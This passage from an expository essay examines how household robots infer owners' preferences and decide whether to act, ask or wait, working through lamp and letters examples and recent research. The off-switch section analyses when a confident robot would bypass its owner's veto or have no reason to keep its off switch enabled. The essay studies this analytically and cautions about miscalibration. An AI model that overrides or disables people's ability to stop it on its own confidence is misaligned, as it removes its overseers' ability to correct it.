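The system does become more confident that she has a habit of switching the light off. Consider a third hypothesis, that she switches it off half the time for no particular reason. Each evening that she switches it off multiplies the odds of this hypothesis against either of the others by 0.5/0.9. After three such evenings the odds are about 17 per cent of their starting value, and after ten they are less than 1 per cent. A designer who measured only how well the system predicts the switch would see its predictions improve steadily, even though the system had learned nothing about why she has the habit.

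A single evening after the boy has left is better evidence than all of these. Suppose she would now switch the light off on only two evenings in ten if she had been doing it for him. If she switches it off on Sunday, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, so the odds that she likes the dark rise to 13.5 to 1 and the probability rises from 75 to about 93 per cent. If she leaves it on, the ratio is 0.1/0.8 and the probability falls to about 27 per cent. Asking her would also settle it. But if the system has already automated the habit by Sunday, it will switch the light off itself and won't see what she would have done unless she bothers to switch it back on.

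Until then, the system's estimate depends entirely on its starting odds of 3 to 1. Those odds came from whoever designed or trained it, and they amount to an assumption about what people like her usually want.

### Goals and mistakes

The hall light is a mild case because a few days of watching can resolve it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse case, which no amount of watching can resolve because people often fail to do what would serve their goals.

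The owner of the letters has not opened the box in twelve years. Perhaps the owner doesn't care about the letters and is acting rationally. Perhaps the owner wants to read them, or to get rid of them, but keeps putting it off. Each explanation pairs a goal with a degree of rationality, and all of them predict an unopened box.

Armstrong and Mindermann express this with two mathematical objects. A reward function, *R*, scores every action in every situation according to how much the person wants it. A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. To make the problem as easy as possible, the two researchers assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, π, perfectly. The observer then has to find the planner and the reward function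 that produced it, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any reward function at all can fit the behaviour. Whatever *R* one picks, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π. Observation therefore rules out no goal.
2. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Here the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
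3. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at each moment, purely because they do it. In the last, the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst available action. A short program can construct each of these from π. No explanation can be much simpler than π itself, because anyone who has a fitting explanation can easily compute π from it.
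4. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If one reverses the goal and also makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. Someone who treasures the letters therefore looks the same as someone who detests them and consistently acts against their own wishes.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far each decision departs from the person's goals. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need to include such differences.

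The third and fourth steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann support the fifth with examples but do not prove it. If it is right, an observer who prefers simpler explanations will favour the absurd ones over the reasonable one.

Yet people judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer cannot derive these from behaviour alone. A friend who correctly guesses that the owner is avoiding the letters out of grief has seen the same unopened box as the robot, but also has some idea of how grief affects people.

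Designers of household robots assume, without thinking about it, that owners don't hate everything they do. Designers' assumptions matter more when several explanations of an owner's behaviour are reasonable, as they are for the letters.

Machine learning researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes at random but rarely make serious ones. In the standard version, the probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × the expected utility of *c*). If *β* is zero, the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option.

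Suppose *β* is 1 and reading the letters in any given month would be worth one unit more to the owner than leaving them alone. The model then gives the owner a 73 per cent chance of opening the box each month, and a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>82</sup> of leaving it shut for twelve years, or 144 months. The robot would conclude with near-certainty that the owner doesn't want to read the letters. But people who put off something painful tend to put it off every month for the same reason, so their mistakes are not random. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of this sort distort the inference. Even if the robot were right about reading, it would be a further leap to conclude that the owner doesn't want to keep the letters.

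*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more forgiving assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. An observer can then recognise what someone was trying to do even when the plan failed, and can give more weight to decisions the person thought about for longer. An afternoon the owner spent packing the box carefully would count for much more than the years when they never thought about it.

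Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that resource rationality may avoid the problem with simplicity. It supplies the normative assumption that was missing, which is that people use their minds sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. Resource rationality is a clear improvement for habits and oversights. It is less obviously right for someone who can't bear to look at a former husband's handwriting, because that person is not short of time or attention.

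### From choices to preferences to values

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised inferring people's preferences from their choices decades before AI researchers relied on this method. Gabriel cites a 1973 work by Sen, along with the result about simplicity, to support the claim that it may be impossible to infer preferences reliably from behaviour without controversial assumptions about human rationality.

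Another of Sen's criticisms applies even if the inference is correct. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. Suppose an elderly woman moves in with her son and keeps her bedroom at 16 degrees Celsius because she has spent her life worrying about heating bills. A thermostat that learns her routine will register a cold room as her preference. In a sense it is, since nobody is stopping her from turning up the heat, but her preference is a poor guide to what would be good for her or what she is entitled to expect.

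Gabriel adds that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, and that their preferences about how others should live may deserve no weight. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment between AI systems and human values.

Behaviour is still useful evidence. Gabriel grants that a system can observe behaviour and respond to it in real time, which helps it avoid doing things that nobody wants. A system that ignores behaviour also needs another source for its idea of what people want. If the thermostat heats the woman's room to 21 degrees for her own good, it replaces her judgement with its designers', and she may like sleeping in a cold room.

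Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even an accurate list of preferences would leave out much of what people value, because a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Suppose the robot learns that the owner prefers keeping the letters to discarding them. It still needs to know why before it can use that preference to decide what else in the room to keep. If the reason is sentimental, it should also keep an old train ticket and can throw out the bank statements. If the letters are evidence in a dispute over money, it should keep the bank statements and can throw out the ticket.

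For this reason, they propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, then weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The owner might consider the letters in terms of memory, privacy and space. Sometimes the weighing fails because the options are good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. If the owner were indifferent between keeping the letters and having a free shelf, a slightly bigger shelf should make them choose the shelf, but for many people it wouldn't. A robot that gives every outcome a single score cannot represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

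A defender of preferences could answer that a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can take in whole histories, including promises and family stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this makes utility functions more expressive, but it also brings back underdetermination, because a function flexible enough to include everything the owner cares about can also fit whatever the owner does. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, or they may value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else.

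They would still use preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality and a single score may work well. Much of what household systems do today is like this, such as choosing a brand of washing powder, which rarely requires anyone to weigh memory against order.

Other researchers would look for the values behind the preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options. It defines values as criteria that people use to choose and that are not merely a means to something else. The robot would then look for the owner's criterion, such as "keep what connects me to people I have loved", and apply it to the train ticket. Unless the owner stated that criterion, the robot would have even less direct evidence for it than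 for the preference.

The field as a whole has not made this change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample was drawn from papers that cite four influential works, three of which are about learning from human feedback, so it may favour researchers who work with preferences. But companies also use human feedback to train many language models.

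Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy preferences. A good assistant is aware of its own ignorance, doesn't carry a preference from one context into another without good reason, and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. This ideal gives the robot a sensible way to behave when it doesn't know what the owner wants, but it doesn't help the robot find out.

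### Evidence in the surroundings

The state of a home is also evidence of what the people who live there want, and it takes them no extra effort to provide. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a room that someone crosses every day, that person has probably been taking care not to break it. A robot can infer this even if its instructions never mention the vase.

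In their method, the robot considers different goals that a person, Alice, might have had. For each goal, it works out all the ways she could have acted up to now and how likely each one was, then adds up the probabilities of those that would leave the room as it is. It adopts the goal θ that makes the room's present state *s*₀ most likely, which is the goal that maximises *p*(*s*₀ | θ).

Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. When they told the robot only to go to a purple door, it walked around a vase in its path. In another world it found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and began picking them without instruction. A robot following a simpler rule, such as "change as little as possible", would also have avoided breaking the vase, but it would never have picked an apple.

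A third test involved a toy train that ran on batteries. The robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and that the train was still running. It correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she didn't want batteries. Either wish would lead to nearly the same scene. The mistake did no harm because both wishes led the robot to put the remaining battery in the train. In a home, a robot that made the same mistake might use up batteries someone was saving for a torch.

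The method also failed when the robot had been given Alice's starting position and a vase stood far from any route she would have taken. She would never have come near the vase, so the robot couldn't infer from its being intact whether she cared about it, and walked straight over it. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it did consider pasts in which she might have broken the vase.

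The letters may be like the distant vase. If the owner moved the box from house to house, its presence is good evidence that somebody wanted it. If it has sat behind the lamp since the day the owner moved in, it may be there because nobody had a reason to go near it. The robot would need to know the history of the house to tell the difference.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of an untrodden carpet next to a paved path. The robot can reasonably infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet and that it should too. But the carpet may also be clean because it arrived yesterday. Shah and colleagues gave their robot full knowledge of how its world works and a hand-written list of the features that might matter, and they say these assumptions are unrealistic. They also assumed that Alice was noisily rational. In a real home, much of what a robot finds is the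 result of tiredness, arguments and things people meant to fix, so a broken lamp in the storage room doesn't show that anybody wanted it broken.

Two years later, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of the practical obstacles. The original method had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. The newer one learns to simulate a person's actions backwards from the present and learns which features to look at. From a single snapshot, it could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator. However, the snapshot came from an agent performing the skill optimally, which is an easier starting point than a cluttered cupboard that a family has shared for years.

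Newer work on household robots also records what people do. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that watches its user and estimates how much walking, lifting or remembering each task requires. It treats tasks the user does alone as examples of unwanted help, and tasks the user asks it to do as examples of wanted help. When a request is vague, the robot uses a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input) to suggest possible tasks, then ranks them by how well they fit the situation and how closely they resemble help the user has asked for before.

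This narrows down a request like "give me a hand" using evidence about a particular person, and the robot keeps updating its estimate in case the person's health changes. It also assumes a lot about why people do things for themselves. Someone may carry the laundry upstairs alone because they enjoy the exercise, because the robot is slow, or because they are embarrassed to ask. In the last case, the robot learns to offer less help to someone who wants more. Aliasghari and Nejat report that the robot's suggestions can match the demands of a user's earlier requests, but this does not show why the user did the other tasks alone. Their robot at least offers its best guesses and lets the user choose, so a wrong guess wastes only a moment of the user's time.

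### Common sense from language models

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot asked to tidy a desk with a painstakingly built Lego sports car on it. Most people would know not to take the car apart and put the bricks in a box. The paper uses this example to show that a language model has learned a great deal about how people treat things they have made, but still needs information about what is on the desk. If the robot can see only part of the car, the car could be an advanced model or something a toddler put together.

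Kwon and colleagues' robot therefore examines objects more closely and uses what it finds to decide, combining a language model with a vision-language model. They tested the approach on photographs of 70 real surfaces that needed cleaning. On average, it did 12.9 per cent better than methods without this closer examination, and 15 per cent better in experiments with a robot.

People write constantly about what others wanted, should have done and later regretted, so a language model picks up many of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply. This solves part of the problem that simplicity could not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, such as "helpful", by learning how people use them. A robot with such a model doesn't have to take seriously the idea that its owner hates everything they do.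 It can also identify grief as a possible reason for leaving a box closed, even if nobody programmed that in.

But assumptions that hold for most people may be wrong for a particular household. Suppose the robot looks closely at the car and correctly concludes that a toddler built it. Most people would say the car can go back in the toy box, but these parents may have kept it on the desk for six years because it was the first thing their son made. A better camera would not help, because the bricks look no different from those in a car that a child threw together yesterday.

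People's assumptions about each other also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A language model learns from the writing of many such people. If it treats an unopened box as a sign of indifference, that may reflect whose writing it learned from more than it reflects the owner.

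In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to represent the robot's uncertainty as well. The model proposes a small set of things that a user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. They chose this method because nobody can list every possible wish, and because there may be no trustworthy estimates of how likely each wish is or how likely a person with that wish is to say particular words. The model's scores replace the probabilities in the hall-light example. If both explanations fit the woman's behaviour equally well, a good model should score them about equally, and the evidence will still not decide between them. If the model never proposes a visiting grandson as an explanation, observing more dark evenings will not add that explanation to the set.

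On a set of household planning tasks, their assistant satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of the users' preferences. A competing system, trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, satisfied 44 per cent. The users were language models playing people with particular wishes. Such users can state their wishes when asked, which a person who hasn't opened a box for twelve years may not be able to do. Even with users like these, and the chance to ask them questions, the better assistant left more than two in five preferences unsatisfied.

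## When should the system act, ask or wait?

A household system often has to choose whether to act, ask or wait before it knows what someone wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule for making that choice. Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had built LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

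### The action threshold

The rule considers four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × u(acts, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(acts, unwanted)

and the expected utility of not acting is

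*p* × u(doesn't act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(doesn't act, unwanted).

Only two differences between these utilities affect the decision. Let *B* be the gain from acting when the user wants the action, which is u(acts, wanted) − u(doesn't act, wanted). Let *H* be the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, which is u(doesn't act, unwanted) − u(acts, unwanted). Acting is then better whenever *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. Solving for *p* gives the action threshold, the probability of being right above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting:

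*p*\* = *H*/(*H* + *B*)

Suppose an owner seems to have fallen asleep with the lamp on. Switching it off saves the owner a trip across the room if the system is right, but leaves them briefly in the dark if it is wrong. If these two outcomes matter equally (*H* = 1 and *B* = 1), the threshold is 0.5, and the system should act on whichever reading is more likely.

Now suppose the robot in the storage room could recycle the letters. A clear shelf is again worth 1, but losing letters that the owner wanted is worth −99, so the threshold for acting is 99/100 = 0.99. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the owner wants the letters gone should leave them alone, because the expected value of recycling them is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9. This follows Rudner's argument that the more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be.

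The threshold also changes with the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so *H* and the threshold rise. Wanted help is more valuable when the user is in a hurry, so *B* rises and the threshold falls. Even if two people are equally likely to want the lamp off, a system could be right to switch it off for someone dozing in front of the television and wrong to do so for someone who may be threading a needle.

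### The price of a question

Horvitz added asking as an option. Asking is usually better than doing something the user doesn't want, but worse than doing what they want without asking first. This produces two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

To find them, suppose that a question costs *c* in time and annoyance and always gets a reliable answer. After the answer, the system acts only if the user wants it to. Compared with doing nothing, which has a value of 0, the options are worth:

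- acting: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*
- asking: *pB* − *c*

Asking is therefore better than waiting when *p* is above *c*/*B*. Asking is better than acting when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − *p*)*H*, is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*H*.

| | Action threshold without questions | Ask if *c* = 0.05 | Ask if *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (*H* = 1, *B* = 1) | 0.5 | *p* from 0.05 to 0.95 | never |
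| Letters (*H* = 99, *B* = 1) | 0.99 | *p* from 0.05 to about 0.9995 | *p* from 0.6 to about 0.994 |

The lower limit for asking is the same for the lamp and the letters because the benefit is the same. If the robot estimates only a 3 per cent chance that the owner wants the letters gone, it should leave the box on the shelf and not mention it. Above the limit, asking about the letters remains worthwhile until the robot is almost certain that the owner wants them gone.

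A question about the lamp may not be worth asking if it would wake the owner. If *c* were 0.6, for example, asking would beat waiting only at probabilities above 0.6 and beat acting only at probabilities below 0.4, so it would never be the best choice. In general, asking can be the best choice only if *c* is less than *HB*/(*H* + *B*), which is 0.5 for the lamp and 0.99 for the letters.

The value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve if we learn something before making it. In the hall-light example, the system was 75 per cent sure that the woman likes the hall dark. If *H* and *B* are both 1, switching the light off is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the system knew her preference, it would switch the light off only when she wanted that, which is worth 0.75. Knowing her preference therefore adds 0.25, so asking is well worth it if the question itself subtracts only 0.05.

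How disruptive a question is depends heavily on when the system asks it. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long people read a message before they turned to their calendars. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offers until the user was likely to be ready. A household robot can time its questions in the same way. It might assign a penalty of 0.6 to phoning the owner in a meeting about a box of letters, and 0.05 to raising it over dinner. Nobody has opened the box in twelve years, so waiting another six hours will do no harm, and the robot should work on the paint tins until then.

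Waiting can also answer the question for nothing, as it would with the hall light once the grandson has gone home.

### Doing less but doing it correctly

So far the robot can only recycle the letters or leave them. One of the twelve principles in Horvitz's paper is to match the precision of a service to the uncertainty, with a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user take over instead of guessing an appointment.

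In the storage room, doing less could mean putting the letters in a labelled box by the door. The owner gets most of the benefit, say 0.8, because the shelf is clear. If the owner wanted the letters left where they were, carrying them back is a small nuisance, say 0.4. The threshold for this action is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. At 90 per cent confidence, boxing the letters has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.68, compared with −9 for recycling them. Recycling is the better choice only when the robot is more than 99.8 per cent sure.

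Almost all of the gain comes from reducing *H*. The robot knows no more about the owner, but a mistake no longer matters much, so the principle is especially useful to a system with little information. The robot can also combine it with a question, by clearing the shelf in the morning and asking about the box in the evening. The difference between mistakes that people can undo and mistakes they can't is one reason for hard limits, which prevent the system from taking certain actions whatever it infers or is told.

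If an owner asks for an empty storage room and finds forty labelled boxes in the hallway, the robot hasn't helped much, because the owner now has forty decisions to make at once. Postponing decisions works best when the robot does it only for the few things that might matter, so it needs some idea of which things those are.

Other principles in the same list also reduce the harm from bad guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly, and the system should make its offers easy to refuse. Horvitz's model for this behaviour was a courteous butler. In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character made offers aloud. It disappeared if the user said "not now" or "go away", or closed the message. If the user said nothing, it apologized and disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want its help.

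### Weighing questions in ordinary language

LookOut had to estimate the probability of one kind of wish, and its designers knew in advance what that wish was. Someone who asks a robot for an omelette may have a dozen wishes about it that nobody has listed. The method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed, called REVOIR, extends the same reasoning to such cases. It treats a conversation as an assistance game, which is a formal model in which a machine helps a person whose goal it does not know and must learn. At each turn, the assistant goes through these steps:

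1. It updates its belief about what the user intends, using a language model's scores for the possible intentions as weights.
2. It estimates the value of asking. The model drafts some candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the answer that a user with each intention would give, updates the weights, and estimates how well the assistant would then do. The assistant averages these results and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer.
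3. It estimates the value of acting immediately. If the user will be able to correct it, this estimate also includes the chance of a second attempt, minus the cost of the correction.
4. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

Whether a system should ask or act can depend on how easily a mistake can be corrected. Suppose a robot is 60 per cent sure that the owner takes dairy milk in an omelette and 40 per cent sure that the owner takes oat milk. An omelette made with the right milk is worth 1, and the bother of a question subtracts 0.05, so asking is worth 0.95. If the robot starts cooking without asking, and having to send back a finished omelette subtracts 0.3, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, and the robot should ask. But if the choice were between two radio stations, and having to say "the other one" subtracted only 0.05, acting would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95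 = 0.98, and the robot should act. When a correction is no more trouble than a question, a system that tries something will annoy people less than one that asks, because they have to correct it only when it guesses wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to mistakes that can't be corrected, such as losing the letters once the lorry has gone.

Assistants that ask in order to reduce their uncertainty keep asking until they are sure enough of what the user means, whether or not the answers would change what they do. A robot like this might ask whether the letters date from 1987 or 1988. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had assistants built on a small language model answer ambiguous factual questions, and the user could correct them. An assistant of this kind needed almost 12 questions and corrections per conversation, while REVOIR needed between two and four and gave slightly better answers.

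In the household test, the assistant had to prepare breakfasts in a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects, for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences with about two questions per task, while the model trained to ask clarifying questions asked nearly ten and satisfied 44 per cent. An assistant that always asked put about 22 questions to the user and satisfied 51 to 52 per cent.

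The figure of 59 per cent slightly overstates how well the assistant does with a new user, because the examples it was given included preferences from the user it was serving. For users who were not in the examples, the figure was 56 per cent, and with no examples at all it was around 50 per cent. Even a model given every preference from the start satisfied only 65.5 per cent, so much of the failure came from planning and cooking the breakfast, not from a lack of information about the user.

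The simulated users answered from a written list of preferences, whereas real people forget, contradict themselves and change their minds. In a test with factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a simulated user reply to a fifth of the questions with something like "Just go with your best guess", and the method still worked well. They call testing with real users an important next step.

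Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning agents, which decide whether to ask while thinking about the task, tended to ask less as their reasoning effort rose. They think the agents used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether the request was clear. The finding comes from the factual questions and may not apply to household tasks. One model in that test handled ambiguity by covering every interpretation. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the various versions. A robot can't do this when it has to choose between keeping the letters and recycling them.

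### Why a machine might let people stop it

The same mathematics gives a machine a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a person, but doesn't know what *U* is. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either switch it off or let it go ahead.

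A rational person will let the robot proceed when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so by waiting the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. This holds even if the robot is confident. Suppose it is 99.5 per cent sure that the owner wants the letters gone, which is above the action threshold of 0.99. Recycling them without asking is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5. Announcing the plan and waiting is worth 0.995, because the owner will save the letters in the one case in 200 where the robot is wrong.

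Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. It also depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence about what they want. If the robot thought the off switch was triggered at random, it would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to leave the switch enabled.

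The argument weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't. In their model, a robot defers less as it becomes surer of the goal and as the person makes more mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes a robot having less incentive to defer when it is too certain about what someone wants and knows that person to be irrational.

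Suppose an owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whatever the subject, and the robot knows this. For the lamp, where *H* and *B* both equal 1, the robot does better to bypass the owner once it is more than 90 per cent sure it is right. For the letters, it should keep deferring until it is about 99.9 per cent sure, because the owner's veto protects against a much larger loss. The model in the paper assumes that people are more reliable than this and rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake.

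A household robot's weak point is its estimate of how often its owner makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes. An owner who tells the robot to burn the letters may be making a mistake in a bad week, or may have waited years to feel able to do it. If the robot classes every surprising instruction as an error, it will conclude that the owner has poor judgement and, by its own reasoning, listen less. This danger is greatest for people who already have trouble being taken seriously, such as someone in the early stages of dementia.

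Whether an assistant should defer also depends on what it and the person can each see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an assistant can always defer if it sees only a blurred version of what the person sees. But a household robot may have seen something that the owner hasn't, such as mould on the letters. An owner deciding from a text message at work would then lack a fact that matters. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less. In one example, an assistant can run some code or ask first, and the person's decision depends on which version of the software is installed. The assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes runs the code without asking when they can see the whole number. Better information can't make the expected result worse for the two of them, but it doesn't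 guarantee that the assistant will wait.

### Can the probabilities be trusted?

All of this assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that, for example, the things it is 90 per cent sure of turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time. Calibration matters most where *H* is large. Suppose that when the robot reports 99.5 per cent confidence about the letters, it is right only 95 per cent of the time. It calculates that recycling them is worth 0.5, but the true value is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4. The same overconfidence about the lamp would lower the true value of acting only from 0.99 to 0.9, so switching it off would still be the right choice.

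Vision-language models are often overconfident, according to Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. They worked with a robot arm that generates several possible movements and predicts the result of each one. A model describes these results in words, then picks the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". To correct the model's overconfidence, Yuan and colleagues used a statistical method called conformal prediction:

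1. They collected 80 example tasks and marked every correct option in each.
2. For each task, they recorded the lowest probability that the model had given to any correct option.
3. They set a cut-off low enough to admit all the correct options in a chosen share of tasks, which was 85 per cent.
4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If one movement is left, it carries it out, and if several options are left, it asks. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the demonstration.

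The researchers also had the model list the person's possible unstated intentions before it scored the options. Without this step, if someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole "on my dominant-hand side" and every movement it has generated ends at the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose that hole. With it, the model considers that the person may be left-handed.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to put a cup in a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty". Letting an uncalibrated model select the movement raised the success rate by 45 per cent when the instructions were clear, but only by 15 per cent when they were ambiguous, as in "move the cup to a bin". Calibrating the model and letting the robot ask added another 15 per cent in the ambiguous cases. These figures are rough because there were only 20 trials of each kind.

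Yuan and colleagues also had the model reason step by step, which often made it see ambiguity everywhere and ask nearly every time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite with reasoning agents. The tasks and models were different, but the results suggest that more reasoning doesn't reliably help a model judge when to ask.

The method guarantees that the robot will keep all the correct options in at least the chosen share of cases, provided that new cases resemble the examples and the model describes the predicted results accurately. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could reach 85 per cent by doing very well with cups and badly with keepsakes. The method counts a cup in the wrong bin and a letter in the recycling as equal mistakes, so it can improve the estimate of *p* but not of *H*.

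A target of 85 per cent is also far below the 99.95 per cent at which the robot may stop asking about the letters. With 80 examples, the method could not certify even 99 per cent, so a robot given that target would have to keep every option and ask every time. Certifying 99 per cent takes at least 99 examples, and certifying 99.95 per cent takes at least 1,999. No manufacturer has that many test examples of boxes of letters from former husbands. For rare things with a high *H*, the robot should therefore not act on its own probability, however high it is.

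### Where the gains and losses come from

Someone also has to choose values for *H* and *B*. LookOut came with defaults, which users could replace with their own. Users could also set the thresholds directly, which is easier but equivalent, because *H*/*B* = *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*). A user who sets the threshold for acting at 90 per cent therefore implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Few people would notice this implication, and fewer would apply the same ratio to everything in the house.

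The action threshold is 0.99 when *H* for the letters is 99, but it would fall to 0.9 if *H* were 9 and rise to 0.999 if *H* were 999. No measurement could justify choosing one of these values over the others. The owner may not know how much the letters matter until they are gone, and *H* leaves out the sister's loss unless someone decides to count it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think two things can be good in such different ways that no single scale covers both. If that is true of keeping the letters and clearing the shelf, *H* has no correct value.

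A language model can guess at *H*, just as it can guess at what most people treasure, and its guess will usually be good enough to separate old letters from old newspapers. A rough figure is enough in many other cases too, because the decision to ask is less sensitive to *H* than the decision to act. If the penalty for asking is 0.05 and the robot is 90 per cent sure, asking is better than recycling for any *H* above 0.5. The robot can therefore decide to ask if it suspects that losing the letters would be bad, even if it can't tell whether the loss would be 9 or 999 times as large as the benefit of gaining a shelf.

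### Answers that tire or mislead

These calculations assign every question the same penalty. At 0.05 per question, asking about every object in a storage room of 200 would add up to a penalty of 10, which is ten times the value of a clear shelf, and the owner would be more irritated by the hundredth question than by the first. REVOIR considers only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose benefit comes only after a second question. A person would ask a few broad questions at the start, such as "Is there anything in here that belongs to someone else?"

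A system can also choose wrongly after asking a question. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) showed people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site pictures of similar objects, with a request such as "bring me a drink" and a robot's question about which one. When a vision-language model wrote the question freely, it identified the right object from the answer 79.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 88.5 per cent when the robot asked about the single visible feature that best separated the objects and was easy to remember. Participants also found these questions the easiest to answer. In an earlier survey of 1,200 people, the easily remembered features were usually colour or printed text, while size and material came near the bottom.

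Even with the better questions, more than one answer in ten led to the wrong object. Some of these failures may be the model's fault rather than the person's, and Terashima and colleagues allowed only one question per object, with no chance to correct a mistake. This hardly matters for a cold drink. But suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the owner wants the letters gone, and that one answer in ten leads it to do the wrong thing. Asking and then acting on the answer is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 99 − 0.05 = −0.23, which is worse than leaving the box alone. A distracted "yes, fine" from the next room is not enough to justify throwing out something irreplaceable, so the robot should show the owner the letters and ask again.

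### When nothing seems worth asking

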